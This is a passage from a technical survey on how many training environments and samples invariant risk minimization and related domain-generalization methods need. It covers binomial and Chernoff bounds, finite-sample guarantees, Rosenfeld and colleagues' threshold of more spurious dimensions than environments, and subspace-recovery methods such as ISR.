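In the example, $t$ is 0.146, below the midpoint of 0.175. Both relative entropies are then 0.065, and $9.21/0.065$ gives 142 environments. Summing the exact binomial probabilities lowers the number again, to 107, with rejection at 16 or more flags.

| Calculation for 100 features, $p = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.01$ | Environments |
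|---|---|
| No false flags ($q = 0$), exact | 26 |
| $q = 0.05$, exact binomial sums | 107 |
| $q = 0.05$, relative entropy with the best threshold | 142 |
| $q = 0.05$, Hoeffding with the midpoint | 295 |

The first row is the noiseless formula from the previous section. Its 26 environments suffice only if a single flag is proof of a change. A false-flag rate of only 5% raises the requirement about fourfold, to 107. At that rate, a stable feature has only a 26% chance of drawing no flags in 26 environments, so a team that treated one flag as proof would discard about 74% of stable features. More environments would make this error worse, and with 107 the team would discard nearly all of them.

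The number of environments needed also rises steeply as $p$ approaches $q$. If $p$ were 0.06 instead of 0.3, the relative-entropy bound would be about 38,000 environments.

### Trading samples for environments

The rates $p$ and $q$ depend partly on how much data each environment supplies. Let $\rho$ be the share of environments in which a spurious relation truly differs from the usual one, and $w$ the chance that the test detects the difference there. In the remaining environments the spurious feature behaves like a stable one and draws a flag with probability $q$. So

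$$p = \rho w + (1-\rho)q, \qquad p - q = \rho\,(w - q).$$

More samples per environment push $w$ towards 1 and $q$ towards 0. The gap grows towards $\rho$ but cannot exceed it.

Suppose a marking on X-rays agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time in most hospitals and 60% of the time in the other 30%. The test raises a flag when the measured rate is more than ten points away from 80%. For 100 features and $\delta = 0.01$, the relative-entropy bound, with a normal approximation for the measured rates, gives these numbers:

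| Patients per hospital | False flags $q$ | Detection $w$ | Hospitals | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | 85% | 418 | 10,450 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 93% | 163 | 8,150 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 98% | 77 | 7,700 |
| 200 | 0.04% | 99.8% | 47 | 9,400 |
| 400 | below 0.001% | almost 100% | 36 | 14,400 |
| unlimited | 0 | 100% | 26 | – |

Going from 25 to 100 patients per hospital reduces both the number of hospitals and the total number of patients needed. Beyond 100, the team needs fewer hospitals but more patients in total, which makes sense if signing up a new hospital is expensive. The team always needs at least 26 hospitals, the number required without noise, because extra patients cannot replace a missing hospital.

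Extra hospitals can't always make up for small samples either. Wu and colleagues point out that when each environment has few samples, every local estimate of the relation is biased, and adding environments doesn't remove the bias. The bias is harmless once it is smaller than the discrepancy their method has to detect, which requires a moderately large sample in each environment. In the threshold rule, a bias strong enough to push $q$ above $p$ would make the wrong decision more likely with every new environment.

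### ERM and IRM with finite data

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, gave the first finite-sample analysis of IRM and compared it with ERM. They loosened the constraint so that the IRMv1 penalty, averaged over the training environments, only has to be below a small slack $\epsilon$. The penalty is the square of an average gradient, and squaring a noisy estimate of that average tends to overestimate the penalty. Ahuja and colleagues therefore pair the samples within each environment and multiply the two gradients in each pair. The expected value of these products is exactly the squared average gradient.

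Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over $H$ candidate predictors then give a total number of samples, across all environments, that is sufficient. In the table, $L$ is the largest possible loss, $L'$ is the largest gradient, and $\nu$ is the amount by which the learner's risk may exceed the minimum.

| Type of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | the larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4H}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ |
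| Confounded or anti-causal | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$, for the wrong predictor | $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$ |

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between environments but the average label for any given input does not. IRM therefore has no features to discard, and it approaches the same predictor as ERM. When $H$ is large, the first of IRM's two terms determines its sample-size bound, and that term is only slightly larger than ERM's. With a million candidate predictors and $\delta = 0.01$, the difference is under 4%.

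In the confounded case, a hidden factor influences both the label and the spurious feature. In the anti-causal case, the label produces the spurious feature, as with colour in Coloured MNIST. In both cases, as the number of samples grows, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious feature, while IRM ends up within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal predictor.

These expressions do not include the number of environments, but they assume that the environments are varied enough. In the confounded and anti-causal cases, this requires a number of environments that grows like $d^r$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input and $r$ is the degree of the polynomial that generates the label. For a linear model, the number grows in proportion to $d$. The samples in the table are needed in addition to this. Parulekar and Shakkottai found an error in the proof for linear models in an early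 version of the paper. The corrected version reaches the same main conclusions.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested the comparison on four variants of Coloured MNIST. Their covariate-shift variant has no label noise, and colour goes with the digit only because of how they select the images. In the confounded variant the colour follows the random label flips. The anti-causal variant is the original problem, and the hybrid mixes the last two mechanisms. Every variant has two training environments. The entries are test errors in per cent, ERM first and IRM second, averaged over ten runs:

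| Training images | Covariate shift | Confounded | Anti-causal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

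Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM is consistently better. In the other three variants, the best stable rule has an error of 25%, and ERM's error is far higher at every sample size. IRM does no better than ERM with 1,000 images and hardly any better with 5,000, although two environments are enough in principle. It improves only when each environment has several thousand images. In the confounded variant, its error is still 45% with the full dataset, not much better than guessing.

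Some of the failure at small sample sizes could be due to overtraining rather than to the sample size itself. IRM always trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 512 images, so it passed through the smallest training set hundreds of times and the largest only about ten times. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no gradient left for the penalty to act on.

### Later finite-sample guarantees

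Invariant causal prediction, the older statistical method behind IRM, has a one-sided guarantee for finite data. It keeps the chance of selecting a variable that is not a direct cause below a level the user picks. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, object that it may do so by selecting no variables, since its tests have no guaranteed power. In the terms used above, it controls $q$ but not $p$.

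Fan and colleagues' method is for linear regression. It penalises a selected variable if the variable is still correlated with the prediction errors in any environment. They prove error bounds that hold for finite samples and a finite number of environments. Two environments can be enough, provided that every set of variables that would bias the pooled regression has different best-fitting coefficients in at least two environments. A team that draws its environments at random has to draw enough of them to meet this condition.

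Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, do assume random draws. They call a representation approximately invariant if the gradient is small, rather than zero, in each training environment. For linear causal models with $d$ variables, on the order of $d^4/\delta'$ environments ensure that such a representation stays approximately invariant in a new environment with probability $1-\delta'$. They also work out how many samples each environment needs. They don't require the environments to lie in general position, an assumption they consider much stronger for finite samples than for infinite ones. The factor $1/\delta'$ plays the same role as $1/p$ in the binomial model, since ruling out rarer exceptions takes more environments.

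*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives the most recent of these guarantees, using kernel methods to cover nonlinear relations. It assumes a minimum margin between invariant and non-invariant sets of variables. The required sample size has one term for screening the variables, which grows with the logarithm of their number, and a dominant term for estimating the relations. The threshold rule has the same imbalance because it depends on the number of candidates through $\ln m$, but on the square of $p - q$, which poor measurements shrink.

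Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that for ERM on pooled data, the samples needed per domain fall in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a floor that more domains cannot lower. The proof has a gap because it assumes that one rule fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no higher than separate rules fitted to each domain, when separate rules always do at least as well. For example, if two domains give opposite labels to the same inputs, any single rule is wrong half the time on average, whatever the sample size.

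### Tolerating failure in a few domains

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) give a sounder account of labelled data across domains in *Rural Readiness*. They study a diagnostic tool that research hospitals develop and rural clinics then use. They make no assumption about how the $k$ source hospitals resemble the clinic, and an adversary may choose all of them. They assume only that some rule in the class under consideration has an error of at most $\alpha$ in every source hospital.

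No learner can guarantee a low error at an arbitrary clinic, so the goal is relative to a benchmark set of rules. The strict benchmark contains every rule whose error is at most $\beta$ in each source hospital, where $\beta$ is a tolerance above $\alpha$. At any target clinic, the learner must do nearly as well as the set's worst rule there. If the source hospitals are informative, every rule in the set does well at the clinic. If they aren't, the guarantee is weak. The relaxed benchmark also includes rules whose error exceeds $\beta$ in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the hospitals.

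The cost depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\, k\,\big(d + \ln(1/\delta)\big) \quad\text{(strict)}, \qquad \frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d + \ln(1/\delta)\big) \quad\text{(relaxed)}.$$

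For the hardest classes, these upper bounds are also lower bounds. With 1,000 hospitals, tolerating failure in 1% of them cuts the number of labels needed to roughly a tenth, and tolerating failure in 10% cuts it to a hundredth. For a constant $\gamma$, the total depends only on $d$, not on the number of hospitals.

The strict version needs many labels because a rule may fail in just one hospital. Dwork and colleagues build a hard case in which one good rule is mixed in with many bad ones. The bad rules fall into $k$ groups, and each group fails in a different hospital and works well in all the others. Only labels from that hospital can expose them, so the learner needs enough labels from every hospital to tell good rules from bad there. A rule that only has to do well in the $k$ known hospitals takes on the order of $k + d$ labels rather than $kd$.

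The relaxed version has to exclude only rules that fail in more than a share $\gamma$ of the hospitals, and such a rule fails in a randomly chosen hospital with probability above $\gamma$. One of their two algorithms therefore picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of patients and flags every rule whose error in the batch exceeds the midpoint of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It repeats this many times and returns a rule with the fewest flags. This is close to the threshold rule, with prediction rules in place of features. The batches are just large enough that the algorithm flags a rule outside the relaxed benchmark at least 24 times as often as the good one, at rates of about $3\gamma/4$ and $\gamma/32$.

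Both rates are small, so the number of batches needed depends heavily on the choice of inequality. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number would grow as $1/\gamma^2$, and at $\gamma = 0.01$ it would be nearly a hundred times the number required by the relative-entropy bound. Dwork and colleagues use a bound that adapts to rare events, so the number of batches grows only as $1/\gamma$. When $k$ is very large, most hospitals contribute no labels.

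A few labels from the clinic itself would not reduce what is needed from the training environments in the worst case. They start to help only when there are about $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the learner may make. With that many labels, the clinic could train its own rule from scratch.

The number of hospitals is a separate matter. Suppose they are random draws from a meta-distribution, and the learner returns a rule from the relaxed benchmark. Dwork and colleagues prove that the share of new hospitals in which this rule's error clearly exceeds $\beta$ is at most

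$$\gamma + C\big(\sqrt{\gamma a} + a\big), \qquad a = \frac{d_{\text{dom}}\ln^2(2k) + \ln(2/\delta)}{k},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d_{\text{dom}}$ is the domain shattering dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of success and failure across domains the rules can produce. More labels improve the error estimates for the hospitals at hand, but $a$ shrinks only as $k$ grows, so the number of hospitals still has to keep pace with $d_{\text{dom}}$. The first term, $\gamma$, does not shrink even then. A shortcut that fails in fewer than 1% of hospitals can survive a tolerance of 1%, and the worst-case risk that IRM is meant to control includes exactly those hospitals.

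## Why does IRM need more environments than there are spurious dimensions?

The counts so far are for spurious features taken one at a time, and the union bound extends them to a long list of features with few extra environments. But IRM searches for a representation, which can add features together so that a change in one cancels a change in another. Even if every spurious feature varies between the training hospitals, some combination of them can look perfectly stable.

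### Two features whose sum stays stable

In a simple example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and there are two spurious features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Given the label, the features are independent and normal with variance 1. Their means are $y\cdot(2,0)$ in environment 1 and $y\cdot(0,2)$ in environment 2, so only $z_1$ is informative about $y$ in the first environment and only $z_2$ in the second.

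For any normal feature $v$ with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, dividing one bell curve by the other gives the log-odds of a positive label:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr[y=1\mid v]}{\Pr[y=-1\mid v]} = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\,v.$$

The feature therefore has the same relation to the label in two environments exactly when its coefficient $2\mu/\sigma^2$ is the same in both. The sum $z_1+z_2$ has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so its coefficient is 2 in both. The table adds a third environment, with means $y\cdot(-2,0)$.

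| Coefficient in the log-odds | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ alone | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| $z_2$ alone | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 2 | 2 | −2 |

If a team trains only on environments 1 and 2, the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. Its sign matches the label 92% of the time in both environments. In environment 3 the relation reverses, and the sign matches the label only 8% of the time.

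IRM uses the sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$ even when a stable feature is available. Suppose the stable feature has mean $y$ and variance 1. A rule based on it alone is right 84% of the time in every environment. The best rule that also uses the sum is right 96% of the time in the two training environments but 28% of the time in the third. IRM minimises training risk among the rules that satisfy its constraint, so it selects the rule that uses the sum. ERM finds the same linear rule, because the pooled data are symmetric in $z_1$ and $z_2$ and its best weights on them are equal.

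Training on all three environments solves the problem. A combination $a_1z_1 + a_2z_2$ has means $2a_1y$, $2a_2y$ and $-2a_1y$ in the three environments, and the same variance in each. The means are equal only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both zero, so it takes three environments to rule out every combination of two spurious features.

A third environment with means $y\cdot(1,1)$ would not help, because the sum would again have mean $2y$. The points $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ lie on one line, and a team could collect any number of environments on that line without changing the sum's mean.

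Zhou and colleagues warn that their diversity measure $\gamma$, which looks at the spread of each feature separately, can miss this. They add a measure that covers all directions, built from the differences between the environments' means $\mu_e$:

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is zero when some combination of features has the same mean in every environment. For environments 1 and 2, the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the sum of the two features. Adding the third environment changes the eigenvalues to 24 and 8. Wu and colleagues give a similar two-feature example, where the pair of features looks as stable as the one truly stable feature until a third environment is added.

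A team that could measure $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately would discard both after two environments, because it would see that each had changed. IRM usually works from pixels or other raw measurements, which mix the underlying features together, so its search has to cover every combination of them.

### The general-position theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first result on how many environments rule out all such combinations. It concerns linear regression, with

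$$Y^e = \theta\cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

The label is a weighted sum of the stable features $Z_1^e$, with fixed weights $\theta$, plus noise $\varepsilon^e$ that has mean zero and is independent of those features. The spurious features $Z_2^e$ may be correlated with the noise in any way, and such correlation makes them useful for prediction. The learner receives only $X^e$, a vector of $d$ numbers that mixes the two kinds of feature through a fixed matrix $S$. The theorem assumes that some linear map recovers $Z_1^e$ from $X^e$.

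Let the representation $\Phi$ be a matrix of rank $r$, so that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other $d-r$. The training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$ if there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and if, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]\,x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\varepsilon^e\big],$$

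one for each environment, span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Under this condition, a predictor built on $\Phi$ that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Let $x$ be the difference between the predictor's weights on the inputs and those of the stable rule. Under squared error, the best linear classifier's errors are uncorrelated with the features it uses. So if the same classifier is best in every training environment, $\Phi$ sends each of the vectors above to zero. Since $\Phi$ has rank $r$, the vectors it sends to zero form a space of only $d-r$ dimensions. In general position, the vectors above span more than $d-r$ dimensions for every non-zero $x$, so $x$ must be zero and the predictor is the stable rule.

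With 100 inputs, the theorem requires 200 environments if $\Phi$ has rank 1, 101 if it has rank 10 and 53 if it has rank 50. A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer environments because the discrepancies can go undetected only in the directions it discards.

Arjovsky and colleagues called this result pessimistic because the requirement grows with the size of the representation matrix, and they reported that two environments are often enough in practice. Their simulations had ten stable and ten spurious features. At rank 10 the formula requires 13 environments, but with only three, IRM came closer to the true weights than ERM did. They suspected that in such problems only the stable representation can match across even two environments, and they left identifying those problems to later work.

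Rosenfeld and colleagues raise two further objections. The theorem describes what follows if a solution has rank $r$, but nothing connects the rank to the objective that IRM minimises, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the solution IRM returns. The number of environments the theorem requires also depends on the number of raw inputs, so images with thousands of pixels would need about as many environments as pixels, even if they had only a few underlying features. The small two-colour images of Coloured MNIST have 392 input values, for which the formula gives 784 environments at rank 1. Kamath and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to Coloured MNIST, because flipping a label at random is not the same as adding independent noise.

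### The threshold in the Gaussian model

Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the raw input dimension with the number of spurious dimensions, and they showed what goes wrong below the threshold. Their model is a larger version of the two-feature example. A label $y$ is $+1$ with some fixed probability and otherwise $-1$, and the features are

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

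The $d_c$ stable features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. (The subscript in $d_e$ stands for "environmental", and $d_e$ is the same in every environment.) The learner sees $f(z_c, z_e)$, from which the features can in principle be recovered, and has unlimited data from each environment. The target is the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best use of all the stable features and uses nothing else.

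Their main linear result, Theorem 5.1, assumes that $f$ and the representation are both linear, so that the representation has the form $Az_c + Bz_e$. It has two parts, with $n$ for the number of environments:

- If $n > d_e$ and the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier has $B = 0$. It ignores the spurious features.
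- If $n \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation with $B \neq 0$ satisfies the constraint, and its risk is strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

Their Corollary 5.2 shows that exactly minimising the IRM objective yields the optimal invariant predictor if and only if the number of training environments $n$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, better optimisation doesn't help, because the predictor that minimises the objective uses spurious features.

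The second part rests on an explicit construction. With $n \le d_e$ environments, look for a direction $p$ of length 1 and a number $\tilde\mu$ such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

This is a set of $n$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. Since the means are linearly independent, it has a solution for $\tilde\mu = 1$ if $p$ may have any length, and rescaling the shortest such solution to length 1 gives the largest possible $\tilde\mu$. The single feature $p^\top z_e$ then has mean $y\,\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. By the log-odds formula its coefficient is

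$$\frac{2\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu}{\sigma_e^2} = 2\tilde\mu,$$

which is the same in every training environment, even though the mean and variance of the feature may differ between them.

The representation that outputs $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ therefore satisfies the IRM constraint. The stable and spurious features are independent given the label, so adding one doesn't change the best coefficients on the others. Including $p^\top z_e$ lowers the risk because it is informative about the label. In the two-feature example, $p$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\tilde\mu$ is $\sqrt2$, which recovers the sum with coefficient 2.

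If there are fewer than $d_e$ environments, some directions are perpendicular to all the training means. Features in these directions have mean zero for both labels, and their best coefficient is zero in every training environment, so the representation can include them too. The rank of $B$ is then $d_e + 1 - n$, and each further environment lowers it by one, reaching zero at $n = d_e + 1$.

When the variances are equal, the equations require all the means to lie on a common hyperplane perpendicular to $p$. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, which can always pass through two points but usually not three. In three dimensions it is a plane, which can always pass through three points but usually not four. In $d_e$ dimensions it takes $d_e+1$ points in general position to rule out a common hyperplane, which is why IRM needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions.

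The same count appears in related work. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) finds the spurious directions from differences in class means between environments. It needs $d_e$ linearly independent differences, so its basic form needs $d_e+1$ environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) also requires more than $d_e$ environments for a variant of IRM, and its proof doesn't assume binary labels or Gaussian noise.

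### Unequal variances

The threshold of $d_e+1$ is exact when the spurious features have the same variance in every environment. When the variances differ, one more environment may be necessary. The proof then relies on a second non-degeneracy condition, that a ratio computed from the variances and the linear relations among the means takes at least two different values. This condition can hold only with at least $d_e+2$ environments, because with $d_e+1$ there is a single linear relation among the means, which gives the same ratio for every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless describe the condition as a lax requirement that fails only with probability zero.

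A small example shows that this is more than a gap in the proof. Take one spurious feature and two environments, so that $n = d_e+1$. The stable feature has mean $y$ and variance 1. The spurious feature has mean $y$ and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean $2y$ and variance 3 in the second. Consider the score

$$(1+\sqrt2)\,z_c + z_e.$$

The score has mean $3.41y$ and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean $4.41y$ and variance 8.83 in the second. Twice the coefficient of $y$ divided by the variance is 1 in both, so the score satisfies the IRM constraint. It predicts $y$ correctly 90% of the time in the first environment and 93% in the second, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone, so IRM would select it. A third environment would rule it out unless the ratio happened to be 1 there too.

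Rosenfeld and colleagues allow the variance to differ between environments but assume that all spurious features share it within an environment and vary independently. One might hope that richer differences would give IRM more to work with. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, tested this by giving each environment its own covariance matrix, an arbitrary one with random noise added. With $d_e$ environments or fewer and linearly independent means, there is still a non-zero weight vector $u$ with

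$$u^\top \Sigma_e u = u^\top \mu_e \quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of the spurious features. The variance of the score $u^\top z_e$ then equals the size of its mean, so its coefficient is 2 everywhere.

Each of these equations describes an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. In the two-feature example, the ellipsoids are circles of radius 1 centred on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They cross at the origin, which represents using no spurious feature, and at $(1,1)$, which is the sum. The third environment's circle is centred on $(-1,0)$ and does not pass through $(1,1)$. Chen and colleagues prove the general case using a theorem from topology, which implies that the surfaces almost always meet at an even number of points. Since the origin is one of these points, there must be at least one other.

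### How the threshold shows up in a simulation

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on data from their model, with three stable and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the stable features, and 99.8% using the spurious features as well, if the test environments resembled the training ones. The harder test reversed the sign of every spurious mean.

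With up to six environments, IRM behaved almost exactly like ERM, doing well on the ordinary test and failing badly on the reversed one. With seven or more, its accuracy on the reversed test was close to that of the optimal invariant predictor. In a few runs, IRM found the stable rule with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect this happened because, with six environments, the misleading solution is a single point, which an optimiser can easily miss.

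The result also required careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate, without which training converged to the ERM solution. With enough environments, the stable rule minimises the objective, but the optimiser may still fail to reach it.

### A predictor with no stable features at all

The sum in the two-feature example might seem a minor addition to a rule that is otherwise sound. Rosenfeld and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 shows that it can be the whole rule. With $n \le d_e$ environments and linearly independent means, there is a predictor that uses only spurious features, satisfies the IRM constraint, and makes fewer mistakes than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

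$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}.$$

The left side is the distance of the constructed feature's mean from zero, in standard deviations, and the right side is the same distance for the best combination of stable features. If one label is more common than the other, the theorem needs a second condition, which even a small separation of the means satisfies. In the two-feature example, the left side is 1.41 and the right side is 1, so the sum alone reaches 92% accuracy and the stable feature 84%.

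How often the inequality holds depends on $\tilde\mu$, which has no simple formula, so Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated it with randomly drawn means. When the variance was 1, the left side stayed close to $\sqrt{d_e - n}$. The right side averages about $\sqrt{d_c}$ if the stable means are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The purely spurious predictor therefore loses its advantage only at about $d_e - d_c$ environments, or about 90 with 100 spurious and 10 stable dimensions.

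In these simulations, each new environment below the sharp threshold makes the best remaining shortcut a little weaker, because it moves the hyperplane through the means closer to the origin. With 95 environments in this example, some shortcuts remain, but they are less accurate on their own than the stable features.

### When only some environments add a constraint

A short derivation, which none of these papers contains, combines the threshold of $d_e+1$ with the binomial model. Suppose that each sampled environment supplies a new independent constraint with probability $p$ and otherwise supplies nothing. IRM then needs $k = d_e+1$ informative environments, and the simplified Chernoff formula becomes

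$$n \ \ge\ \frac{d_e + L + \sqrt{L^2 + 2d_eL}}{p}, \qquad L = \ln(1/\delta).$$

For $d_e = 100$, $p = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $L$ is 4.61 and the square root is 30.70. The numerator is 135.3, so 677 environments are enough. If every draw were informative, 101 would do. With the same $p$ and $\delta$, other numbers of spurious dimensions give:

| Spurious dimensions $d_e$ | Every draw informative | Exact binomial sum | Chernoff formula |
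|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 96 | 127 |
| 100 | 101 | 616 | 677 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 5,341 | 5,504 |

Most of the increase comes from dividing by $p$. Collecting 101 informative environments takes 505 draws on average, and guarding against an unlucky sample adds another 111 draws, calculated with the exact sum.

Exposing 100 features one at a time, with the same $p$ and $\delta$, takes only 42 environments. There are far more combinations of features, so exposing those takes many more environments. A grid that comes close to every direction in $d_e$ dimensions needs a number of points exponential in $d_e$. A union bound over the grid depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to $d_e$.

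Like the Gaussian model, the derivation assumes linear features, unlimited data in each environment and, for $k = d_e+1$, equal variances. With unequal variances, $k$ is $d_e+2$, which raises 677 to 683. The derivation also treats the first environment like the others, although it always counts. Correcting for that gives 672.

A more doubtful assumption is that $p$ stays the same from draw to draw. The formula remains valid if the chance of a new constraint is at least $p$ at every draw, whatever the team has already collected, but new constraints may become harder to find. For example, a population might have 101 equally common kinds of hospital, where hospitals of one kind are identical as environments and IRM needs one of each. The first hospital is sure to be new, but once the team has 100 kinds, the chance that the next hospital is of the missing kind is only 1 in 101. The binomial model's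 formula for many features, with kinds in place of features, gives 927 hospitals for a 99% chance of seeing every kind.

### Why near-duplicates add almost nothing

Two hospitals with the same spurious means and variances give the same equation for $p$, so the second doesn't narrow the solutions. Neither does a hospital whose equation follows from those of the others, even if it looks quite different from each of them. The environment with means $y\cdot(1,1)$ above is an example.

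In theory, an environment that nearly duplicates another still counts as an additional environment. Suppose the third environment in the two-feature example has means $y\cdot(2.1,0)$, close to those of the first. The three points no longer lie on a line, so no combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$ satisfies the constraint exactly. But the best coefficient on the sum $z_1+z_2$ is 2.1 in the third environment and 2 in the others. The IRMv1 penalty for this mismatch is tiny, so with a moderate penalty weight the model still uses the sum, even with unlimited data.

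With limited data, the mismatch is also hard to see. The sum multiplied by the label averages 2 in one environment and 2.1 in the other. With $N$ samples in each, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of $2/\sqrt N$, so the true difference of 0.1 reaches twice the standard error at 1,600 samples per environment. Halving the difference would quadruple that number. Zhou and colleagues find the same scaling in their model, where the number of samples required grows as $1/\gamma^2$ if the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least of order $\gamma^2$. For this third environment the smallest eigenvalue is 0.007, compared with 8 for the environment that reverses the sum.

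The $p$ in the derivation therefore depends on sample size as well as on how hospitals differ, as the revealing probability does. An environment counts only if it differs enough from what the earlier ones already imply.

A team with too few environments can't easily create more by dividing its data. Random subsets still count as one environment. Splitting by a recorded variable can produce distinct environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find.

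Fewer environments are needed when spurious features vary together. If all the means, in training and at test, lie in a subspace of $q$ dimensions, combinations outside that subspace carry no information about the label. With equal variances, $q+1$ environments in general position are then enough. The 1,000 scanner features from the binomial model count as one dimension if they all grow stronger or weaker in proportion, so two different brands would be enough to identify them as spurious. The requirement therefore depends on how many independent ways the spurious relations can change, which is seldom known for real images.

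Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$, to be large, far exceeding the number of stable dimensions, with fewer environments than either. In their slides on the work, they write that having more than $d_e$ environments "seems unachievable in practice". They suggest that under the right assumptions a method might need only about $\sqrt{d_e}$ or even $\log d_e$ environments.

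## Can other methods manage with fewer environments?

In the Gaussian model where IRM needs more than $d_e$ environments, some methods need only two. IRM compares one quantity for each candidate feature, the average label given that feature, so each new environment adds one equation and removes one dimension of misleading combinations. A method can use fewer environments if it compares more quantities in each one or considers fewer candidates, but either approach needs assumptions that IRM doesn't make.

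### Comparing class means and covariances

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use linear algebra to find the stable features before training a classifier. Their method, invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), works in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where the learner sees $x = Az_c + Bz_e$. The fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ mix the stable features $z_c$ with the spurious features $z_e$.

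The version called ISR-Mean averages the inputs with label $+1$ in each environment. This average is $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$. The first term is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's average from another's leaves $B(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})$, which depends only on the spurious features. With $d_e+1$ environments in general position, these differences span every direction in which the spurious features affect the input. ISR-Mean finds these directions by principal component analysis, keeps only the directions perpendicular to them, and fits an ordinary ERM classifier to what remains.

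In the earlier example with one stable and two spurious features, the positive-class averages in the first two environments are $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$. Their difference is $(0,2,-2)$. The stable feature and the sum of the spurious ones are both perpendicular to this difference, so ISR-Mean cannot distinguish between them. The third environment's average is $(1,-2,0)$, which adds the difference $(0,4,0)$ and leaves only the stable feature perpendicular to both differences. ISR-Mean thus needs as many environments as IRM does when variances are equal. But its steps have no misleading local solutions where an optimiser could get stuck, and unequal variances do not raise its requirement to $d_e+2$.

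ISR-Cov compares covariance matrices instead. Among inputs with label $+1$, the covariance in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$. The first term is again the same everywhere, so for two environments the difference is

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

If the two variances differ at all, the difference between the two environments' covariance matrices gives every spurious direction, so two environments are enough. The difference between their means gives only one direction, even if there are 100 spurious dimensions.

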